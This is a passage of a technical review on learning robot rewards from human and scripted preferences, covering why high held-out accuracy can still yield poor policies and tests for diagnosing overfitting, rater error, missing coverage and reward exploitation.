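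This setting is hard because a single label covers a full attempt of 100 steps, but it is easier than human comparison in that every pair has a clear winner. The reward models received only the position and rotation of the gripper and whether it was open. With no measurement of the block or the bowl, they had to recognise success from the arm's movements alone. A model could do this by learning a coincidence, such as where failed attempts tend to end. Zhou and Biyik didn't train a robot policy on these rewards, which would have tested whether the models had learned such a coincidence.

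### Human preferences on a physical robot

Earlier tests on physical robots often used no human raters. Hejna and Sadigh's Franka experiments, for instance, used rewards learned from scripted labels in simulation. Torne and colleagues collected human preferences on videos of a real Franka arm for four tasks: setting a table, plating toast, folding shorts and putting a cube into a chosen bowl.

In Freeform Preference Learning, a rater watches two full attempts and compares them on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or the quality of a fold, instead of choosing the better attempt overall. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for some tasks, but for the toast task the raters wrote their own, using 41 different labels. A vision-language model with about four billion weights then learns a separate score for each criterion. The policy learns to imitate the recorded attempts with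 their scores included in its instructions, so a user can ask for high scores at run time.

Raters judged 239 to 325 pairs per task. In the toast task, 295 pairs gave 1,477 separate judgements. The researchers compared this method with two versions that ask for one overall preference, one using the same number of pairs and the other 800 to 1,625. They tested each method in 20 attempts per task.

| Training | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average success |
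|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

Collecting three to six times as many overall preferences barely changed the average, so a shortage of labels can't have been the main problem. Torne and colleagues attribute the problem to asking which attempt is better overall. If one attempt moves the toast with the gripper's fingers and the other uses the spatula but drops the toast, neither is clearly better. A scripted teacher would always return an answer, because someone has already decided how to weigh hygiene against dropping the toast.

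The cube task exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers designed it to test whether a user can choose the bowl at run time. A policy that can't take such a request has about a one-in-three chance of picking the right bowl. Without that task, freeform preferences average 73% and the larger set of overall preferences 39%, which is still a wide gap. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes, freeform preferences scored 84% and overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty of three runs.

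The paper doesn't state how many people supplied the preferences. Three of its four authors worked on the robot experiments and on collecting data and preferences, so some raters may have known which result the team hoped for. The method also differs too much from *PEBBLE* and *STAR* to test their remedies. It starts from large pretrained models, and its policy imitates recorded attempts rather than searching for high-reward behaviour, so it has fewer chances to exploit errors in the reward model.

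In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tackle a different labelling problem on a real UR5e arm. Their labels describe the style of a demonstration, such as passing near an obstacle or far from it, but do not rank the styles, so the method needs no comparisons and learns no reward model. They train a style recogniser on one task, freeze it, use it to label demonstrations of another task, and then train the policy on those labels.

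The researchers transferred path preferences from moving objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl, and shot preferences from air hockey to billiards. Each task had 100 demonstrations, split evenly between two styles. The arm followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning without style labels on the new task, which is about what chance would give with two styles. It completed the task in 38 trials with preference transfer and 36 with ordinary fine-tuning.

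In a simulated test by Hong and colleagues, a recogniser labelled 100 demonstrations of where to place an object and got 10 wrong. The policy trained on these labels followed placement requests 83% of the time, compared with 98% when trained on correct labels. The recogniser made no mistakes in labelling the height at which the arm grasps an object, yet the policy followed those requests 90% of the time, compared with 96% in the run with labels supplied by the experimenters. Because the two sets of grasp-height labels were identical, the six-point difference must come from variation between runs. The 15-point gap on placement is therefore probably due partly to the wrong labels and partly to chance.

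## Why can a reward model with high held-out accuracy produce a bad policy?

Real tasks have no true reward to check a policy against, so the best measure available before the robot starts training is often the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the test set is small, the measured accuracy can be wrong by chance. Even a correct measurement can mislead, because it covers only the behaviour in the recorded clips, and the policy may soon behave differently.

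### What 40 test comparisons can show

Suppose a rater supplies 200 comparisons and the experimenter keeps 40 for testing. The reward model gets 34 right, or 85%. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40), or 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, from 74% to 96%. A second model that got 37 right would score 92.5%, but the two could still be equally accurate. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 540 test comparisons, nearly three times as many as the rater supplied in total.

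This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if they share trajectories. If test pairs share trajectories with training pairs, the model can score well by memorisation. Even if all the test trajectories are new, misjudging one can make the model get several pairs wrong.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that compares videos of a simulated robot arm. For one task, pairing four successful attempts with 31 failures gave 124 pairs, and the model picked the success in 96.0% of them. If the pairs were independent, the confidence interval would run from 92.5% to 99.4%. Because the pairs share attempts, Nie and colleagues resampled whole attempts instead, which lowered the bottom of the interval to 87.9%. On another task, with only two successes and five failures, the model scored 70%, with an interval from 20% to 100%.

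Held-out accuracy also depends on how hard the test pairs are. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, tested how well three general reward models ordered pairs of attempts. They were right 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. High accuracy on mostly easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can make fine distinctions.

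### A wrong reward with a perfect score

Suppose a robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the reward model has learned −d.

| Position of the spoon | d | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
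| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind | −30 | −30 | 30 |

If the spoon approaches from the front in every recorded clip, the two rewards are identical on all the data. They give every pair the same margin and loss, so no test set drawn from these recordings, however large, can distinguish them. But the learned reward is higher when the spoon is behind the head than when it is at the mouth, so training a policy on that reward favors moving the spoon past the mouth.

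A few clips from behind the head might not expose the error either. If 2% of the test pairs contain such a clip and the model gets them all wrong, it can still score 98%.

The remedies for overfitting don't help here. The learned reward is a straight line and the true one has a bend in it, so penalizing large weights doesn't push the network toward the true reward. Label smoothing and ensembles can't distinguish the two rewards either.

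Tien and colleagues found this error in their simulated feeding task, where most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model correctly ranked spilling the food below feeding the patient, but it scored moving the spoon towards the back of the head higher than both. They use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low test error but yields a poor policy when optimised.

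### High accuracy and low success on three tasks

Tien and colleagues trained policies on the rewards learned from 780, 7,140 and 52,326 synthetic comparisons, the same datasets in which overfitting shrank with more data. They trained each policy for a million steps and averaged three runs for each dataset. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy on pairs from separate test trajectories, followed by the policy's success rate. The last column gives only the success rate of policies trained on the true reward.

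| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9% / 4% | 96.2% / 5% | 96.6% / 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89.1% / 6% | 96.0% / 44% | 97.6% / 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9% / 0% | 91.8% / 0.3% | 92.8% / 1% | 97% |

Only the feeding and itch-scratching models trained on 780 comparisons had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Policies trained on them almost never succeeded, but these results alone can't show how much of the failure was due to overfitting.

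Reward models trained on the largest dataset, with 52,326 comparisons, had nearly the same training and test accuracy on all three tasks, so they barely overfitted. Yet the reaching and scratching policies still failed almost every time.

More data helped the feeding policy a great deal, and its success rate rose along with the reward model's accuracy. On the reaching task, the reward model trained on the largest dataset had the best test accuracy but produced the policy with the worst average true return. That return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest, compared with −5.6 for policies trained on the true reward, even though the success rate rose from 4% to 10%.

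Poor policy training can also produce a bad policy. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, with the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The learning algorithm had found behaviour that the learned reward rated highly, so the fault was in the reward.

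The same check gave the opposite result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward model trained on the largest dataset predicted 99.7% of the validation comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it did poorly. The policy trained on the true reward scored 816 points under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. So the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but policy training had failed to find the better behaviour.

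In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it had also learned a slight correlation between speed and reward from the training data. Suppose it adds 0.01 points per step for each unit of speed. If speeds in the labelled clips stay below 5, the bonus is at most 0.05 points per step and hardly affects any ranking. If the arm can spin at a speed of 200, the bonus is 2 points per step and may outweigh everything the robot could gain by reaching.

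### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden information

The reaching task's true reward depends on five of the reward model's 13 inputs, which describe the gap between fingertip and target and the torques on the two joints. The other eight, such as joint angles and speeds, are distractors. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to how many remained, but test accuracy changed only slightly.

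Removing distractors didn't help the feeding policy, because its main error involves the spoon's distance from the mouth, which matters for the true reward. On a real task, the designer may not know which measurements to leave out, and a camera image contains many irrelevant details.

Noisy labels also damaged policies without lowering test accuracy much. Tien and colleagues replaced the error-free teacher with flawed ones like those in the *B-Pref* benchmark. Rewards learned from the stochastic teacher and from the teacher that skips pairs of poor clips had test accuracy at least as high as those learned from the error-free teacher, but produced far worse policies. The stochastic teacher got fewer than 3% of its labels wrong. With such noise, more data seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed the same. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation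 accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Missing information can do as much harm as irrelevant information. In a separate test on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the measurements that describe the food from the reward model. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model had these measurements. A policy that also lacked them but was trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%. So a robot can learn to feed someone without food sensors, but the reward model needs measurements of whatever the rater is judging.

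Itch scratching was the hardest case. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements it needed to detect a scratch. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved drastically only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network relied on simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory because these were easier to learn than a rule that combines several measurements.

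Tien and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the policies. They first trained a classifier to distinguish labelled behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and used it to penalise the policy for behaving unlike the labelled data. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and performance got even worse. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward model's.

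They then collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all earlier ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy remained poor. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that new labels don't always fix a misidentified reward. Christiano and colleagues had better results with labels collected throughout training.

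### How optimisation magnifies a rare error

A short calculation shows when a small average error is enough. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the learned one and e = |r̂ − r| for the error at a single step. Let J(π) be the average true reward per step of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. If π* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one, the loss from using the learned reward is

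J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle term can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward. The first term is at most the average error over the steps that π* takes, and the last is at most the average error over the steps that π̂ takes. So the loss is at most the sum of those two averages.

A reward model's average error can be higher on the situations a policy visits than on the labelled clips. If the policy visits a situation ten times as often as it appears in the clips, an error there counts ten times as much. If C is the largest such ratio across all situations, the reward model's average error under the policy can be up to C times its average error on the clips.

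In the feeding example, suppose the spoon is 30 cm behind the mouth in one of every 1,000 labelled steps, and at or in front of the mouth in the rest. The learned reward is wrong by 60 points in that one step, so its average error on the clips is 0.06 points per step. If a policy keeps the spoon 30 cm behind the mouth 90% of the time, the learned reward's average error rises to 54 points per step, 900 times as large. If the policy spends the other 10% at the mouth, it averages 27 points per step under the learned reward and -27 under the true one.

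If the clips never show the spoon behind the head, no finite C exists, and even zero error on the clips does not guarantee a good policy. Low error ensures a good policy only if the clips cover both good behaviour and what the trained policy does. It is hard to check in advance whether the clips cover the trained policy's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on the learned reward. Optimisation also tends to increase C because it moves the policy towards situations that the reward model overrates.

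Held-out accuracy is a weaker guarantee than average error, because it counts only which clip scores higher and ignores by how much.

### Labels that miss the current policy

During training, the reward most needs to be accurate for behaviour near the current policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the usual ways of choosing pairs don't account for this. A pair can be very informative about the reward in general but show behaviour that the robot no longer produces, so its label does little to improve the next policy update.

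Overall test accuracy can also obscure the effect. Suppose a rater labels ten sessions and the experimenter holds out the same number of pairs from each. If the model gets 95% of the held-out pairs from the first nine sessions right but only half of those from the latest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%, even though it does no better than chance on the behaviour the policy is now being trained to improve.

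Hu and colleagues give a bound on the error in the action values. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average over the state-action pairs the current policy visits, and the action-value network adds an average error of at most α, then the average error of the estimated action values is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount factor. The first term reflects the way reward errors accumulate in action values, and the bound doesn't depend on reward errors anywhere else.

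Its proof assumes that the policy's next step follows the same distribution as its current one. This is true of a robot walking with a steady gait, but not of one that reaches for an object once and stops. The bound also covers only what the policy does now. When the policy improves, it may choose actions it has rarely tried, whose estimated values can still be badly wrong, so new behaviour needs new labels.

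In one small experiment, a point had to travel from one corner of a square towards another, and the reward model was trained on only eight comparisons of five-step clips. When *PEBBLE* chose pairs at random or by disagreement between reward models, the clips usually lay outside the region the current policy visited. Choosing clips from the policy's latest behaviour led to much better performance. The reward learned from these clips differed from the true one, but it was more useful for this task because it penalised detours more strictly.

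To test the selection rule alone, the researchers added it to *PEBBLE* on three walking and running tasks. The rule only requires drawing pairs of clips from a short list of the newest trajectories, often just ten. The current policy was unlikely to take the actions in clips chosen by *PEBBLE*'s usual rule and much more likely to take those in recent clips. Training with recent clips also produced considerably better policies.

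The complete method, QPA, uses a single reward model and picks recent pairs at random. It also draws half of each policy-training batch from recent experience and makes several cropped copies of every labelled pair. The table gives some of the final results, with standard deviations over five runs. An error-free scripted teacher provided the labels. Results for Door Open are success rates, and those for the other tasks are returns.

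| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | *SURF* | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker Walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid Stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
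| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

Hu and colleagues tested three preference-based methods on 15 combinations of task and label budget. QPA had the highest average in all 15, though many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all three of their Meta-World tasks, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' rerun.

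When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the whole replay buffer, which includes older clips, performance on the walking and running tasks declined. But concentrating labels on the current policy also has drawbacks. On some of the four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. McKinney and colleagues' experiments with reused rewards suggest that a reward that is accurate only near one policy may also be a poor choice for training another.

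### Misleading patterns in recorded data

In offline learning, the policy can't produce new clips to correct the reward, so a coincidence in the recordings may go unnoticed. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with such coincidences. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in every recording walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success perfectly, but an agent trained to keep the water calm could do so by standing still.

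In other tasks, the goal is in the same place, or the object to pick up has the same colour, in 90% of the training environments. The recordings therefore contain some evidence against these patterns, but a model that relies on one can still predict most of the comparisons correctly.

Chen and colleagues tried to find the informative exceptions with fewer questions. Their method keeps a ranked list of trajectories and works as follows:

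1. It picks the unranked trajectory whose position in the list would provide the most information about the reward network.
2. It asks the rater to compare this trajectory with a few others until its position is clear, much as one sorts a hand of cards.
3. It derives labels for the new trajectory against every other one in the list, then retrains the network.

On a task where the agent must cross a gap in a row of lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7 with the list-based method, and the standard deviation over five runs fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The number of runs that learned the wrong goal mattered most, so an average over runs can hide a mixture of good policies and complete failures. The method had a clearly higher average on four of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Their experiments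 also kept label noise low, and a wrong answer could do more damage than usual because the method derives many labels from each position in the list.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where their reward model relied mostly on the on-screen score, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the model used the ball's position instead. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. A test set of ordinary game images would not have revealed this difference.

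### Ranking whole attempts correctly

A reward model can also rank complete attempts correctly without giving useful rewards at each step. Nie and colleagues tested this on four simulated manipulation tasks with a vision-language model that estimates progress from 0 to 1. The policy earned the environment's reward for completing the task, plus a smaller reward whenever the estimated progress rose.

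All versions of the reward model first learned from successful attempts, with elapsed time as the measure of progress. Their later training data differed. One version learned to pick the successful attempt from a pair, while another learned from events within an attempt. For example, if the robot drops a cup, the model should estimate less progress after the drop than before it.

The version trained on pairs predicted 95.0% of held-out comparisons correctly across ten tasks and 98.3% on the four tasks used for policy training. The table shows how well the policies did, averaged over five runs.

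| Training of the reward model | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and pairs of attempts | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Events within attempts | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and events within attempts | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Learning to compare attempts with high accuracy made almost no difference to the policy. However, the accuracy figure comes from a separate output of the network, which judges two videos together, while the policy's rewards came from the progress output. In an ordinary preference-based method, the same step scores produce both the comparison and the reward, so the accuracy figure reflects the scores used to train the policy. But wrong step scores can still add up to the right ranking, as in the earlier button-pressing example.

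The scale of the rewards matters too. On recordings in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, the version trained only on events within attempts gave the later state the lower score more often than any other version did. It did so in 58.9% of the checks, compared with 54.5% for the version that produced the best policies. But its estimates over a whole attempt varied by only 0.002 on average, compared with 0.51 for the other version, so the extra reward for progress was close to zero and gave the policy almost no guidance. Rescaling the rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did, might have reduced this problem. Accuracy doesn't measure scale, because dividing every score by 1,000 leaves all the rankings unchanged.

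### When accuracy does predict policy quality

Held-out accuracy can still be useful, especially for ruling out bad reward models. In their *RoboReward* experiments, Lee and colleagues measured the errors of reward models from several stages of training, and of the original vision-language model, on held-out episodes of three simulated manipulation tasks. They then trained policies on each model's rewards. More accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in policy performance.

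These models predicted a progress score from 1 to 5 for a whole episode and didn't learn from comparisons. Lee and colleagues measured the average distance from the correct score, which penalises a large error more than a small one, whereas pairwise accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. The models also ranged from barely trained to fully trained, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. The result supports rejecting a poor reward model but doesn't show that accuracy can identify the better of two models that both score above 95%.

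The policy's starting point probably matters too. Lee and colleagues improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations, so the robots were likely to stay fairly close to familiar behaviour. A policy that starts with random actions and searches for the highest reward has more chances to find situations where the reward model is wrong.

Results from language models fit this explanation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward-model accuracy with regret, which measures how much worse a policy does than it could have done. The two were related, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies with very different regret. Accuracy was generally a better guide when the reward model only chose the best of several finished answers than when it trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Choosing among existing answers leaves less room to exploit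 the reward model's errors.

Greater accuracy may also bring no benefit. *PreferenceEKF*'s better predictions, for example, didn't lead to better policies. And some inaccurate rewards work well. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on true reward values, not comparisons, from a grid world in which an agent earns a point for reaching a goal square. The agent hides the goal when it stands on it, so the model learned to give 1 point when no goal was visible and 0 otherwise.

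With two goals on the grid, one always remained visible, so the model gave about 0 points for reaching a goal instead of the correct 1. But it gave slightly negative rewards everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one. The same reward would fail in a world with an object that makes all the goals disappear, because the agent would learn to go to that object and never reach a goal.

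## How can one tell overfitting from other causes of failure?

When a robot fails under a learned reward, the remedy depends on the cause. More labels can reduce overfitting, but they don't help a policy that hasn't finished learning or correct for a rater who always misjudges the same kind of clip. Watching the robot isn't enough to find the cause. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad policy can result from a bad reward or from poor policy training. A good policy can also hide a bad reward. For example, if a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the robot still goes for A, and the error becomes visible only when A is out of reach.

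### Is the reward at fault?

The quickest check needs no new labels. The experimenter uses the learned reward to score some of the policy's failed attempts and a few good ones, which a person can produce by steering the robot. Both sets should have the same length and starting positions. If the failed attempts score higher, the policy has learned behaviour that the reward favours, so the reward is wrong. If the good attempts score higher, policy training hasn't found the best behaviour under the reward, and longer or better-tuned training may help. The reward can still be part of the cause, because erratic or nearly flat scores make policy training difficult.

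In Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah version of this check, the good policy was trained on the true reward and had a true return of 3,447. Each learned reward has its own scale, so the learned scores can be compared only within a row.

| Comparisons | Learned score, policy trained on learned reward | Learned score, good policy | True return, policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 |
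| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 |

With 780 comparisons, the reward scored the worse policy higher, so the reward was wrong. With 52,326 comparisons, the problem was policy training, but anyone looking only at the true returns would conclude that the extra labels had damaged the reward. On the reaching and itch-scratching tasks, by contrast, the failed policy scored higher at every number of comparisons, so more labels of the same kind didn't correct the reward.

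### Four more tests

If the reward is at fault, four tests help to narrow down the cause:

1. **Held-out accuracy.** Compare the model's accuracy on its training pairs with its accuracy on pairs from separate recordings.
2. **Repeated pairs.** Have the rater judge some pairs again, with the two clips swapped and the repeats mixed in with new pairs. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of answers change, the error rate is therefore 10%, and even a perfect reward model would agree with only 90% of new labels.
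3. **More labels from the same source.** Label more clips of the same kind, retrain the reward and the policy, and see what improves.
4. **Labels on the failed policy.** Pair clips of the failed policy with clips of good attempts, have the rater judge them, and compare the answers with the model's predictions.

The table combines these tests with the score check. It is this reference's own synthesis, not a published procedure.

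| Test | Overfitting | Rater error | Missing coverage | Exploitation by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores of failed and good attempts | Either may be higher | Failed attempts score higher if the errors favour them | Either may be higher | Failed attempts score higher |
| Training and held-out accuracy | Large gap | Random errors lower held-out accuracy; a consistent bias may leave no gap | Small gap | Small gap |
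| Repeated pairs | Same answers | Answers change if errors are random, but not if they are consistent | Same answers | Same answers |
| More labels from the same source | Gap shrinks and the policy may improve | Random errors partly cancel; bias remains | Little change | Little change |
| Labels on the failed policy | Accuracy about as low as on other held-out pairs | With a consistent bias, rater and model agree but are both wrong | Accuracy well below that on other held-out pairs | The model scores the failed clip higher in most pairs |

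Each column describes a cause acting alone, but exploitation requires an error in the reward model, which any of the other three causes can produce. A consistent bias is the hardest to detect because the rater gives the same wrong answer every time. A second rater or a direct measurement, such as a sensor on the drawer, may reveal it.

One can also check for missing coverage without a rater. Tien and colleagues used the confidence of a classifier, similar to the one behind their penalty, to estimate how much the finished policy's behaviour differs from the labelled clips. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can't tell them apart, and about 7.8 if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 at every step. On the feeding task, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model had measurements of the food and 45.7 when it didn't. A large difference suggests missing coverage but doesn't prove it,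 because a skilled policy should also look different from clips of clumsy behaviour.

Another check is to measure how the learned reward responds to small changes in each input. Tien and colleagues did this in the feeding task and found that the learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate after the spoon had passed the mouth. Michaud and colleagues recommend using these responses to form a hypothesis, then testing it on hand-made inputs, such as a state with the spoon behind the head. This can expose an error that doesn't appear in any recorded clip, but it can't show whether the error will affect the policy.

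### An invented case

Suppose an experimenter collects 200 comparisons to teach a robot arm to close a drawer, using 160 for training and keeping 40, from separate recordings, for testing. After training, the arm only taps the front of the drawer over and over.

On average, the learned reward gives the failed attempts 42 points and five good demonstrations 30. The policy has therefore found behaviour that scores higher, and the reward is at fault.

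The model predicts 157 of the 160 training comparisons correctly (98%), but only 30 of the 40 test comparisons (75%). The 95% interval for test accuracy is about 62% to 88%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap could come from overfitting, random rater error or both.

The rater then judges 50 pairs again and changes 7 answers, or 14%. This implies an error rate of about 7.6%, so even a perfect model would match only about 92% of the test labels. At that rate, about 12 of the 160 training labels are wrong. The model fits all but three of the training labels, so it has probably memorised at least nine mistakes. With only 50 repeats, though, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 14%.

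Next, the rater labels 200 more pairs from the same source, and the experimenter splits them the same way. Training accuracy falls to 94% and test accuracy rises to 86%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 8, which shows that the first model overfit. But a new policy trained on the improved reward still taps the drawer, so overfitting to the original sample can't be the whole explanation.

Finally, the rater compares 40 pairs of clips, each pairing tapping with a good attempt, and prefers the good attempt in 38. The model agrees with the rater on only 10 pairs, fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. It consistently overrates tapping, and the policy has exploited this error.

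The tests can't fully explain where the error came from. Suppose only 3 of the 640 training clips show any tapping. The network may have overfitted to accidental details of those three clips, or it may have lacked coverage of tapping and extrapolated wrongly from the other clips. More labels from the same source would hardly help to distinguish the two, because at this rate 100 tapping clips would take more than 10,000 comparisons to collect. Labelling the policy's own clips could correct the reward in either case, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

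Rater error is also hard to separate from overfitting here, because the network overfits partly by memorising raters' mistakes. Either cleaner labels or stronger regularisation could reduce the gap.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

Another test is to freeze the learned reward and use it to train new policies from scratch. If they succeed where the original policy failed, the reward is usable, and poor early rewards or an unlucky training run may explain the original failure. If they fail although the original policy succeeded, the final reward alone doesn't contain enough information for a policy to learn the task.

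McKinney and colleagues argue that researchers should run this test more often, because most papers evaluate only the policy trained alongside the reward. They studied the length of training, which mattered in the HalfCheetah experiments described earlier, and the number of reward models. To study the number of reward models, they used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. They did 20 runs, each with 2,500 synthetic comparisons of 30-step clips.

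The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model and with an ensemble of five. With a single model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing, whereas with the ensemble every new policy did at least as well as the original. Poor policy training can't explain the failures, because the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each reward directly.

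McKinney and colleagues attribute the failures to missing coverage. The original policies mostly stayed in the inside half of the grid, so the labels gave little information about the outside half, and single networks sometimes gave cells there very high scores by chance. The original policies rarely reached those cells, but a new policy optimised over the whole grid could go straight to them. Averaging five networks reduced these chance peaks. The result comes from a small grid with a simple reward, and they caution that the same remedies may not work on larger problems.

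*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applied the same test to its corrected rewards, with three runs per task. The new policies did well, except in the glucose task after much longer training. Longer training gave the same or better results in traffic control and the pandemic task. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This advice is practical, but a new policy that succeeds after that many steps doesn't prove that the reward is safe under longer optimisation.

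The choice of pairs, along with the informative starting reward, probably helped these rewards train new policies. Each simulated label compared an attempt by the current policy with one by a separate reference policy, much like the test that labels the failed policy's clips. When half the pairs instead compared two attempts by the current policy, learning was generally less efficient and less stable. An untrained reference policy worked nearly as well as the usual one for correcting the reward. But a weak reference is less useful for diagnosis, because a policy can beat it and still be far from good.

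### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, as in simulation, experimenters can compare it with the learned reward without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance ignores differences that can't change which policy is best, such as multiplying every reward by 2. It also ignores potential shaping, which adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount. Over a long attempt, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state.

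EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance,

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2].

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

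The result can depend heavily on the chosen transitions. In the earlier spoon example, the true reward was −|d| and the learned reward was −d, where d is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. If both rewards depend only on where the spoon ends up after each step, the first stage just subtracts a constant from each, which doesn't affect their correlation. If the spoon is always in front of the mouth, the correlation is 1 and the distance between the rewards is 0, the best possible result. If the spoon is always behind the mouth, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the worst possible result.

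Tien and colleagues observed a milder version of this on the feeding task, averaging over three runs. On the states used to train the reward, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than the one learned from clean labels (0.165). On the states reached during policy training, the order reversed (0.164 for noisy labels and 0.130 for clean ones). These differences are small, but a comparison of network sizes shows a larger effect.

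| Reward model | Distance on reward-training states | Distance on policy-training states |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network looked slightly better on the reward's training states, but on the states the policy visited, its reward had almost no correlation with the true one. Some faults can be detected on either set of states. When Tien and colleagues hid the measurements of the food, the learned reward's distance from the true one was 0.684 on the training states and 0.699 on the policy's.

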